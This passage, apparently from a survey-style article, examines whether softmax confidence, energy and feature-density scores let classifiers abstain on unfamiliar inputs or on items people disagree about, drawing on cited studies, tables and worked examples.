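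Confidence can also fall too little to trigger abstention. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.949 on familiar images to 0.825 on noise, which would still be above a threshold of 0.8. A score can therefore fall on average and have a respectable AUROC while a system using it still answers most of the time.

In some cases the outputs moved away from the constant. The features grew instead of shrinking when Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, and again when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces in a test of age prediction. Blurring the faces, however, produced the usual drift. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus match a learned pattern more strongly than the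 training examples do, even when its pixel values are in the normal range.

### Using the drift to abstain

Kang and colleagues tried to use this drift toward a constant prediction to make a network abstain. They set a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then trained the network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining has a reward of 0, so a network whose predictions have drifted all the way to the constant will abstain.

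On four image datasets, this system abstained more often as the images became less familiar. It received about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones. But the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold and never abstained. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8, so a classifier using Chow's rule would also abstain if its softmax probabilities approached 0.1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than using a confidence threshold.

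Both methods work only if the constant is a cautious prediction, and it isn't when one class dominates the training data. Suppose 95% of the skin lesions in a training set are benign. A network whose outputs drift to the constant then gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 on an unfamiliar image, well above the threshold of 0.8. A network that predicts rewards would also choose "benign", because always choosing it earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, more than the reward for abstaining.

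## Can these scores tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar but uncertain one?

Softmax confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, but it also falls on familiar inputs whose class is hard to determine, so a low score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better scoring formula wouldn't solve this, because training a classifier only on its own classes provides no training signal for telling them apart.

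### Which known label, or none of them?

Their example is a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs, so its logits depend on whatever features differ between the two animals. When it receives a picture of an airplane, it must still divide all the probability between "cat" and "dog". If the airplane has a feature that cats have and dogs lack, "cat" gets a high probability, even though the picture doesn't look like a cat. Training did not discourage this, because no airplane contributed to the loss.

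*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The network may detect both animals clearly, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so each class gets 0.5. This is the lowest softmax confidence a two-class network can have, even though both animals are familiar to it. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would refer this photograph to a person but could label a photograph of an airplane as a cat.

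Li and colleagues call the first quantity label uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which known label applies. The probability that an input x is unfamiliar is something else. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs among those the system receives, Bayes' rule gives

p(unfamiliar | x) = π · p(x | unfamiliar) / (π · p(x | unfamiliar) + (1 − π) · p(x | familiar))

The class probabilities don't appear in this formula. A score based on them can detect unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that novelty and label uncertainty coincide.

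### Failures in both directions

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many of its photographs show objects from several of its 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images, then scored them with four networks trained on ImageNet and with DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet. The networks were much less certain about the multi-label images than about other ImageNet images. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Scores computed from the logits separated the multi-label images from the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

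Networks can also be certain about unfamiliar images. On the "striped" category of the Textures dataset, every logit score that Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance. In a smaller demonstration, they trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it images of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs covered the same range as on the trucks, so no threshold could have separated them.

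They also tested 14 ImageNet networks on three unfamiliar datasets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities. On the Textures dataset, the largest logit accepted 49% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 60% for softmax confidence. The softmax figure ranged from 71% for a small ResNet to 48% for the largest DINOv2 model.

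For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%. This is no better than chance, since a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones if the score were uninformative. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, Li and colleagues report a figure above 92% in their text, but their table lists 83% to 88%.

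The SNLI result is weaker evidence against abstention than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. BART may well label a caption pair correctly, in which case accepting it is not a mistake. QNLI is the fairer test because BART did not learn to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

### Looking at features instead

Many detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data instead of using the logits. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. Li and colleagues object that this also doesn't measure whether an input comes from a different source, which is not the same as having unusual features. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with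 those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Pearce and colleagues had found similar overlap between digits and boots.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector couldn't do. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

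Another cause of much of the error was that the distance included directions in feature space that didn't help detection. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, though, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images. The features often contain the necessary information, but a detector built only from familiar data has no way to select the relevant part.

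### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, had already shown how ambiguous inputs get confused with novel ones. They created Dirty-MNIST by adding digits with several plausible readings to MNIST. They then trained three networks on it and tested whether each could separate Dirty-MNIST's test digits from Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. The table shows AUROC.

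| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18, with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but ranged from low to high for the clothing, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

To estimate feature density, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, then summed the distributions, weighting each by the size of its class. This needs only one pass through the training data and no unfamiliar examples.

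The method works only if the network gives different inputs different features. LeNet gave some clothing the same features as digits, and its density score did worse than its entropy. The ResNet has residual connections, which help preserve differences between inputs by adding a layer's input to its output. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which keeps small changes from having large effects.

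Density didn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so Mukhoti and colleagues propose using it together with softmax entropy. If the density is low, the system treats the input as unfamiliar and ignores the class probabilities. If it is high, the system uses the entropy to judge whether the label is ambiguous. When they trained on larger samples of Dirty-MNIST, density rose while entropy stayed about the same. This fits the proposal, because more data makes inputs more familiar but doesn't make an ambiguous digit clearer.

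They also explain why a single network's entropy can be misleading even when an ensemble's mutual information, which reflects how much its networks disagree, isn't. Suppose two networks both give an ambiguous digit a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. Given a picture of a shirt, one network is certain it is a 4 and the other is certain it is a 9. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. The mutual information is zero for the digit and 0.69 for the shirt, so the ensemble can tell them apart. But each network alone is uncertain about the digit and certain about the shirt, so using its entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs would flag the digit instead of the shirt.

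Mukhoti and colleagues proved that if an ensemble has clearly higher mutual information for one input than for another, and its average predictions have about the same entropy for both, at least one member has lower entropy for the first input. Nobody can know in advance whether a given network is such a member.

Confusing unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones wastes effort when people have to label the selected cases. In another experiment, the system chose digits for labelling, five at a time, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when the system chose the digits with the lowest density, but never rose much above 50% when it chose those with the highest softmax entropy, because it kept selecting digits that had no clear answer.

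Density is not a general solution, however. On the deliberately misleading images of ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.507 with softmax entropy, 0.539 with energy and 0.594 with density. With a wider ResNet, density reached only 0.632.

### The remedies

One possible remedy is to combine features with logits, in the hope that they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax confidence. The sum improved detection on Textures for many networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, wasn't consistently better than the single scores either. When a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features, they also have the same logits, so combining the two can't tell the inputs apart.

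Outlier exposure teaches the network to be uncertain about some unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a separate image collection called TIN-597 as the outliers. Detection improved on most of their test sets but not on MNIST, which looks very different from the outliers. More seriously, the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on noisy or blurred CIFAR-10 images and on other collections of the same classes, which are unfamiliar images it should still classify correctly. The experiment used only one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may not be typical, but it shows that training a network to reject unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at classifying the ones it should accept.

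Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much the plausible networks disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement can't be the same as novelty, because it shrinks as the familiar training data grows. With unlimited data, a Bayesian method would settle on a single set of weights, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian version of a network's last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

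This argument is most convincing for a small model like that last layer, because enough data can determine its few weights. Deep networks that fit the same familiar data can still differ on other inputs, so an ensemble's predictions for an image of a shirt might still disagree no matter how many digits it was trained on, though this isn't guaranteed.

Adding an "unseen" class comes closest to testing directly whether an input is unfamiliar, but the network learns only what its examples of that class have in common. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This was a severe test, since the network trained on only two kinds of outlier. The extra class in Shah's leaf classifier, trained on more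 varied outliers, worked almost perfectly. How well such a class works depends on how well its designers can anticipate the inputs, which is hard for something like a self-driving car.

Larger networks trained on more data did better, but they improved slowly on difficult cases. For the largest DINOv2 model, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 points of error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best available score performed well below what the model's features allowed. Some networks improved abruptly with almost no change in accuracy, but they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so the "unfamiliar" images weren't really new to them.

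Li and colleagues also reject the idea of simply modelling the familiar data better. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred at 0, and unfamiliar ones come from the same curve centred at 2. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very bad model, centred far below 0, flags the largest numbers and gets 0.92, the best possible result. The bad model scores higher because the unfamiliar numbers are mostly above 0, which can't be learned from the familiar data alone.

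### How well the scores do anyway

The argument shows that nothing in ordinary training forces these scores to reflect how unfamiliar an input is, but it doesn't show how often they fail. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The eight unfamiliar datasets ranged from classes close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial test images. For the standard version, the AUROC averaged over all scores and datasets was 0.891.

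Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the scores only detect errors. They split the familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then compared each group with the unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC for three scores. KNN uses the distance to nearby training examples in feature space, and GRAM compares patterns of activity across many layers with those seen in training.

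| Score | Correct against unfamiliar | Wrong against unfamiliar | Correct against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the three at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. It did much worse when the familiar images were misclassified, as Li and colleagues would predict. GRAM did equally well in both comparisons but was useless for finding errors. A system that needs to catch both errors and unfamiliar images therefore has good reason to use two scores, as Mukhoti and colleagues proposed.

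Even 0.677 is well above chance. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, all 21 scores beat chance on the standard network even when the familiar images were all misclassified, so they detect more than classification errors. Misclassification is only a rough test of uncertainty, though, because a network can be unsure of an image and still classify it correctly.

Energy scores can also fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar but uncertain ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied networks trained on partly incorrect labels. Low-confidence cases made up 93.2% of the networks' errors on familiar images, and their energies overlapped with those of unfamiliar images. A tie between two classes slightly raises −E, so ties alone can't explain the overlap, and the largest logits were probably low too.

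Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that softmax scores look good on standard benchmarks because hardly any of the familiar images are ambiguous, so high entropy nearly always means that an input is unfamiliar. Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a carefully selected dataset, density raised AUROC against house numbers only from 0.944 to 0.979, a much smaller gain than the ResNet's on Dirty-MNIST. Good benchmark results may therefore not carry over to uncleaned data.

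Benchmarks can also make scores look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the "unfamiliar" set of one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Which score works best depends on the network

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, detection tended to get slightly worse, although researchers have often assumed that it keeps improving. The most accurate version reached 80.9%, but its average AUROC was only 0.743. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found the same decline in newer networks from the software library torchvision and traced it to some of the ways the training recipes alter images.

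Two of these methods are MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that training with such methods compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more and weakens scores based on the logits the most.

The type of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of training method and score explained another 21%, while the choice of score by itself explained only 7%. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing the energy, had the best average rank but did unusually well on the standard network, on which researchers typically develop such scores. For networks trained with newer methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM.

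*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a pretrained vision transformer. It used CLIP features to sort the unfamiliar datasets by how close they were to the training data. The table lists scores that were regularly among the best, often with no statistically significant difference between them.

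| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy |
| Close unfamiliar images | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| More distant unfamiliar images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide measures where an input's features lie relative to training examples, fDBD relative to the boundaries between classes, and CTM relative to typical members of each class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. Kernel PCA error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce a new input's features.

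Softmax confidence was among the best scores only for finding errors. One explanation, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take from earlier work, is that when many classes are similar, the probability spreads over several of them even for an ordinary image. The largest logit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how close the other logits are. But it did worse than softmax confidence for the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet-OOD, with an FPR95 of 80.4% compared with 77.4%.

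Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier excluded misclassified familiar images when they tested novelty detection, so that a score would get no credit for flagging ordinary errors. This makes the test cleaner but also removes many of the familiar images that a detector is most likely to mistake for unfamiliar ones. Their results therefore support using energy scores with a convolutional network to detect unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones, but they don't show that energy can tell those images from difficult familiar ones.

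## Why can a score stay high when people disagree?

A classifier's loss compares its probabilities with recorded labels, so the meaning of its softmax confidence depends on how people's answers became those labels. The same disagreement can therefore produce low confidence in one dataset and near-certainty in another.

### One disagreement, four kinds of label

Suppose 60% of people would label an item A and 40% would label it B, and the training set contains many similar items. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, so the ideal confidence in A is the probability that the labeling process produces A.

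If each label is the answer of one randomly chosen person, that probability is 0.60. If the label is the majority vote of m people, with m odd, the label is A whenever more than half of them choose it:

P(label A) = sum over k from (m + 1)/2 to m of (m choose k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(m − k)

For five voters, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. If a rulebook settles the case in favour of A, the probability is 1. The table also includes an item on which people split 75–25.

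| How the label is made | Ideal confidence, 60–40 split | Ideal confidence, 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's answer | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Majority of 5 people | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Majority of 51 people | 0.93 | above 0.999 |
| Rulebook that says A | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system abstains on the 60–40 item in the first two rows and answers in the last two. It starts answering at 17 voters, where the score is 0.801.

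Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that majority labels force a model into false confidence. If 60% of people would say A, a majority of 51 voters will choose A about 93% of the time. An output of 0.93 therefore overstates how many people would say A, but it correctly estimates the probability that the label is A. Training pushes the model toward 0.93 because that output has an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.54 for an output of 0.60.

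With majority labels, the more divided item still has the lower ideal confidence, so a stricter threshold could in principle catch it. But the difference shrinks as voters are added. With 51 voters, the ideal confidence on a 75–25 item is within 0.001 of the ideal confidence on a unanimous one, and a real network's errors are usually larger than that.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed this effect in a simplified two-class model. They proved that a classifier trained on majority labels becomes roughly calibrated to the chance that the majority is right, and that its weights grow with the square root of the number of labellers. They then tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with labels from 39 people for each photograph. Classifiers trained on all the individual labels matched the actual vote shares more closely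 than those trained on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the choice between individual and majority labels made little difference overall, because people were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. In the theory, majority labels are more robust when labellers differ in ways that the classifier doesn't represent.

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, shows the effect of a rulebook. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

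| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The assignment was random, so the people with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as everyone else's. Their labels no longer reflected those views, so a network trained on those labels could be confident about posts that people would dispute.

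### A low score when nobody disagrees

A score can also be low when people agree. The product of 4,827 and 6,359 is 30,694,893, so everyone who multiplies correctly gets a 9 in the ten-thousands place. Predicting that digit is a ten-class classification problem in which the input fully determines the label. But a network that hasn't learned to compute the digit does best by giving each of the ten options a probability of about 0.1, so it abstains if the threshold is 0.8.

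Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, observed this kind of failure in a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication. The loss soon fell to near zero for the first digit and last two digits of the product. For the four digits from the thousands to the millions place, the loss stopped falling while the average probability of the correct digit was still well below 1. Fewer than 1% of the products were entirely right, and a larger network did no better. The small transformer learned the task when the researchers also trained it to predict running sums.

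Even the spacing between digits can be an obstacle. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained another small transformer on the same task. It got 1% of products right when the digits ran together, and 89% in the best of three runs when a space separated them. When it wrote out the intermediate steps, it reached 100%. These figures measure accuracy rather than confidence, and the networks were too small to show how well current language models multiply. But the results do show that how predictable an answer is for a network can change greatly while human agreement about it stays the same.

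*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives this idea a mathematical form. An encrypted message may contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans in the classical sense, but someone who can't decrypt it learns nothing useful. The theory therefore measures how much information a predictor with limited computation can extract. Softmax confidence also depends on the predictor's abilities. It can be low because the labels vary or because the network can't work out a label that never varies, such as the answer to a multiplication problem. Abstaining is sensible in both cases, but the multiplication problem needs a calculator, and asking a panel of people would add nothing.

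### What a 60–40 output can mean

Even when a network's score of 0.60 accurately reflects varied labels, you can't tell from it why they vary. Three invented cases could each produce this score. In the first, 20% of the annotators read the item carefully and choose A, while the other 80% click at random. In the second, the item is a blurred photograph, and each annotator guesses independently, with a 60% chance of choosing A. In the third, 60% of the annotators hold one moral view and 40% hold another.

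| Cause | Share of labels that are A | Same answer when the same person labels again |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | 60% | 60% |
| Unclear input | 60% | 52% |
| Conflict of values | 60% | 100% |

A network trained on one label per person receives only the information in the middle column, so its ideal output is the same in all three cases. The last column would help separate them, but ordinary training data don't include it. Even that column isn't a perfect test, since someone may see the same shape in a blurred photograph every time.

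*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five causes of labeling problems: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, data that lack the necessary information, answers that depend on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong people to ask. The remedies differ, since retraining annotators may help with carelessness but can't restore detail to a blurred photograph. The paper also cites a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, although the task may have been unclear.

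They report that researchers hope to separate opinion from random error by asking the same person the same question twice, but that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research had measured this consistency. Where researchers have measured it, people often contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks that found inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Some of the spread in a typical dataset therefore comes from people's own inconsistency rather than disagreement between them.

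The causes of disagreement also vary between datasets that look alike. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined conflicting labels for names of people, places and organisations. In the English data, 80% of the conflicts came from changes in the labelling guidelines and 10.5% from annotator error. In the Bavarian data, 17% came from guideline changes and 67% from error. The mixture seems to be different again in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. No fixed rule for interpreting a 0.60 could be right for all of these datasets.

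### Energy and an even split

The energy score can miss a split that softmax confidence detects. Logits of (10, 10, 0) give a softmax confidence of only 0.50, but their energy of about −10.69 is lower than the −10.00 for a clear case of (10, 0, 0). An energy threshold that accepts the clear case therefore also accepts the tie. This is reasonable for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, since people can be evenly divided about a very common input.

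Accurate training on individual answers doesn't remove the problem, because the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Logits of (0.405, 0) and (10.405, 10) both give the ideal probabilities for a 60–40 split, but their energies are −0.92 and −10.92, so they could fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

Weight decay tends to make a network's logits average zero. If they always do, the energy ranking of the two three-class examples reverses. Subtracting the averages turns the tie into (3.33, 3.33, −6.67), with an energy of −4.03, and the clear case into (6.67, −3.33, −3.33), with an energy of −6.67. A system that abstains when −E is below 5 would then abstain on the tie but not on the clear case.

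### A new option with an old label

A new item can also get a high score because it matches training items on the features that predicted their labels, even if it differs from them in something people care about.

Imagine a care home that trains a classifier on a panel's past verdicts about menus. The classifier has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the menu meets the nutritional targets, whether it is within budget, and whether it contains cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. No past menu contained any. The lead of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" is

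lead = −3 + 4 · (nutrition) + 3 · (budget) + w · (cultured meat)

An ordinary menu that meets both requirements has a lead of 4 and a softmax confidence of 0.982. The slope of the loss with respect to w, the weight on the cultured-meat input, is the error in the predicted probability multiplied by that input. The input was 0 in every training example, so the labels never changed w, and weight decay shrank it towards zero. The first menu with cultured meat therefore also gets a confidence of 0.982.

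Suppose half the residents welcome the new menu with cultured meat and half object to it on religious or ethical grounds. The system approves it without asking anyone. An energy threshold wouldn't help, because the logits are the same as for an ordinary menu. Keeping each panel member's votes on the old menus wouldn't help either, since none of those votes concerned cultured meat.

A deep network that reads a description of the menu is less predictable. The unfamiliar words would change some of its features, and its confidence might fall. A language model may also have learned from other text that people argue about cultured meat. The example therefore shows only that the training labels don't train the classifier to lower its confidence, not that every new option inherits a confident label. If the network's features preserve the difference, a feature-density score might detect it, but that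 score would react the same way to a new kind of bean that nobody objects to.

### Noticing that the training data leave a question open

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for systems that would handle such a case better. One of its eight topics is inductive ambiguity identification, which aims to build systems that detect when their training data don't settle how to classify a new input, and that ask a person only when necessary.

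Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable about an army network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The training photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloudy skies, so the network learned to classify them by brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user what they meant. Taylor and colleagues say that neural networks don't do this by default because they are often overconfident.

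One approach is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible given the training data. It classifies an input only if all of them agree, and otherwise returns "don't know" so that a person can supply the label. For an American tank in sunshine, the hypothesis about tank type and the hypothesis about brightness give different answers, so the learner returns "don't know".

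In the menu example, one hypothesis might be that a menu is acceptable if it is nutritious and affordable. Another might be that it must also contain no cultured meat. Both fit every past verdict but give different results for the new menu, so the system would request a verdict. Softmax confidence comes from a single fitted set of weights, so it can't reveal this conflict.

KWIK learning has serious limits. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one hypothesis in the set to be correct. If no hypothesis mentions cultured meat, the learner won't ask about it. With a very rich set, the learner asks too often, because every new menu differs from the old ones in many ways, such as the colour of the plates, and some hypothesis will treat each difference as important.

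Some differences between cases don't show up in a system's inputs. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and human judgements to label its successes. An object that looks and weighs the same as a sandwich would pass every check. Hypotheses based on the camera image and the weight can't distinguish it from real food, and asking a person who sees only the same image wouldn't help.

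Inductive ambiguity is also different from human disagreement. After thousands of individual answers to items with a 60–40 split, all the plausible hypotheses may give A a probability of 0.6. The classification is then settled, although people are still divided. The training data don't settle how to classify the new menu, but one person's verdict could settle it for the system while half the residents still object. A system that asks only when its training data are insufficient would therefore ask about the new menu but could miss the disagreement about it.

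### When confidence does estimate the votes

The best objection to this whole argument is that a model trained on many individual answers does estimate vote shares. The first row of the table of ideal confidences shows exactly this, and the bird experiment supports it. For such a model, softmax confidence should fall when people disagree. But the objection depends on several conditions:

1. **The labels must preserve individual answers.** *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per example or one consensus label. A single annotator per example can be enough if different people label similar examples, but not if one person labels them all.
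2. **The annotators must represent the people whose disagreement matters, and must give their own views.** Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. They mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 texts.
3. **The answers must be careful.** Otherwise the model estimates a mixture of opinions and slips.
4. **The network must be able to tell apart items that divide people differently.** If half the items split 60–40 and half split 90–10, a network that can't distinguish them does best by giving all of them 0.75.
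5. **The network must not memorise its training examples.** If it can recognise each example, it can reduce the loss further by giving the one recorded answer a probability of 1.
6. **New items must resemble the training items in whatever affects people's answers.** The menu with cultured meat fails this condition.

Good calibration isn't enough to establish the fourth condition. The network that outputs 0.75 for everything is perfectly calibrated, since A is the label 75% of the time, but its output differs from the vote share by 0.15 on every item. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss much. Such a model can still be far from the correct probability on individual items.

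Baan and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Fitting a temperature to their language model reduced its calibration error against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore recommend comparing a model with the votes on each item, which requires many votes. On a 60–40 item, the observed share has a standard error of 0.22 with five votes and 0.05 with 100, so five votes could easily show near-unanimity or a majority for B.

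## Do the scores fall on images and texts that people label differently?

On images that many people have labelled, softmax confidence tends to fall when people disagree, but the relation is weak to moderate, and many disputed images still get a high score.

### Eight classifiers and two sets of votes

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi ran the broadest test of this. They fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) on CIFAR-10 and FER+, using a single label per image. For CIFAR-10, the human votes came from CIFAR-10H, which has 51 per test image. FER+ contains small greyscale photographs of faces, each labelled by up to ten people with one of eight expressions, such as fear or contempt.

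Human disagreement was measured by the entropy of the votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Softmax confidence was lower where people disagreed more, but the match was imperfect. The rank correlation between the two ranged in size from 0.24 to 0.35 across networks on CIFAR-10H, and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. The entropy of the class probabilities tracked disagreement about as well as softmax confidence did. Averaging that entropy over all eight networks raised the correlation slightly, to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

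Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often all eight networks predicted the same class while people were divided.

| People | Networks | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Divided | Divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They go too far in concluding that agreement among the networks gives no information about ambiguity. They base this on CIFAR-10H, where the networks were unanimous on 93% of the images people agreed on and 78% of those people disagreed on. But this means the networks disagreed on 7% of the undisputed images and 22% of the disputed ones. On FER+, the shares were 19% and 54%. In both datasets, the networks were therefore about three times as likely to disagree when people did, although on CIFAR-10H their disagreement still missed most of the disputed images.

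Agreement among the networks was a much better guide to errors. Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed but the networks did not, most of the networks were wrong on only eight. On FER+, most of the networks were wrong on 9% of the images where only people disagreed and on 36% of those where the networks also disagreed with one another. Someone who cares only about matching the recorded label would have little reason to abstain on the disputed CIFAR-10H images.

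### What stays above a threshold of 0.95

Suppose a system answers only when the average softmax confidence of the eight networks is above 0.95. The first three rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two follow from them.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Images above the threshold | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Average human vote entropy, all images | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Average human vote entropy, above the threshold | 0.057 | 0.156 |
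| Average human vote entropy, below the threshold | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Share of all human vote entropy above the threshold | 64% | 31% |

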